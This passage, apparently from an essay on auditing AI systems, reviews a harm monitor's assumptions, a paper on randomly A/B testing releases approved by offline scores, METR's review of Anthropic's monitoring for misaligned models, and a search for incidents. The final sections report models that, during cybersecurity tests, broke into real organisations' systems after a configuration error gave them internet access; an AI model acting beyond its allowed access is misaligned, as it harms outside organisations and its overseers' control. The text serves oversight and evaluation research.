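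In the matched simulations, the monitor distinguished safe from harmful futures in all 272 pairs after 20,000 attempted observations. In a harder test with 18 combinations of harm rate, group size and missing data, it did so reliably in only four. It also assumes that outcomes are independent, each group's harm rate is stable, the auditor has listed every relevant group in advance, and missing outcomes are no more harmful than recorded ones. Appeals would violate the last assumption if the users who don't appeal are those the system treats worst.

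### Sending some releases to experiments at random

The second paper, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), describes a rule for companies that change a system many times a year. They use it to decide which changes need an A/B test, a randomised experiment on real users. The company first scores each change offline. It releases the change without an experiment if past changes with similar scores nearly always helped users, drops it if they nearly always failed to help, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

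Schultzberg's main example is a customer support agent. The offline score is the share of test replies that a model judges correct, and the real outcome is whether the agent solves the customer's problem. The rule is to release a change that raises the score by at least 2.94 percentage points, drop one that lowers it by at least 3.02, and test the rest. This is meant to keep the share of releases that fail to help at or below 10%.

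Once the company adopts the rule, it stops measuring the real effect of the changes it releases without a test. Developers might find ways to raise the score that don't help customers, such as making replies sound more confident. The largest apparent improvements would then be the least trustworthy, but the A/B tests could still look normal because they cover only changes with middling scores. Schultzberg proves that the same A/B test results are compatible with any failure rate among the untested releases, from 0% to 100%.

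He proposes A/B testing a random share of the releases anyway. The test need not delay a release, because the company can give the change to most users and keep a few on the old version. Since the tested releases are selected at random, they represent all the changes that the rule would have released untested.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes per round, and made high scores stop predicting real improvements from the seventh round.

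| | No random tests | 40% of releases tested at random |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the company detected the problem | 1.7% | 96% |
| Releases per run that failed to help, after the change | 59 | 23 |

Without random tests, the company released about 19 changes per round, and 31% of them failed to help, though the promised limit was 10%. With random tests, it typically noticed the problem after three or four rounds and went back to testing every change. These figures depend on the size of the simulated problem and on the high testing rate. A lower rate would also reveal the problem, but more slowly.

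The release rule relies on strong assumptions: past and future changes must come from the same population, the company must know how precise its measurements are, and the effects must follow a bell curve. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes belonged to a hidden group whose scores predicted little, and 26% of the releases failed to help. The random tests measure the real effects directly, so they need fewer assumptions and could reveal that the rule had failed.

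A precise offline score can also be useless from the start. Schultzberg applied the method to 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, using a model's ratings of how clearly each headline described its article. The ratings were precise but hardly predicted which headlines people clicked, so every change needed an A/B test under the rule.

A social media platform could apply the same idea to its moderation software. It would normally release each new version that did better on stored posts, but for a random share of these versions it would keep some users on the old software. Reviewers would then check random samples of removals and of posts left online from both groups. The platform would learn whether better test scores still meant fewer mistakes.

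### What a developer keeps from the public

Outside reviewers of AI developers also depend on what the companies disclose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. Part of the argument relies on how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of the models, including automated checks of past activity.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the internal version of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader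 of the public version could have trusted the monitoring too much.

The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report and didn't test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Like successful appeals, the withheld examples can't be used to estimate how often a failure happens. For that, METR would need a random sample of the activity that Anthropic's monitor had passed as harmless.

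Giving auditors greater access doesn't always let the public check more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and which conclusions depended on the missing material, so readers know which findings rest on evidence they can't evaluate.

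Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose gaps in a company's own search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

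Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Such incidents are far too rare, at about one in 120 million transcripts, for a random review to check this result. Anthropic could instead hide realistic copies of such incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.
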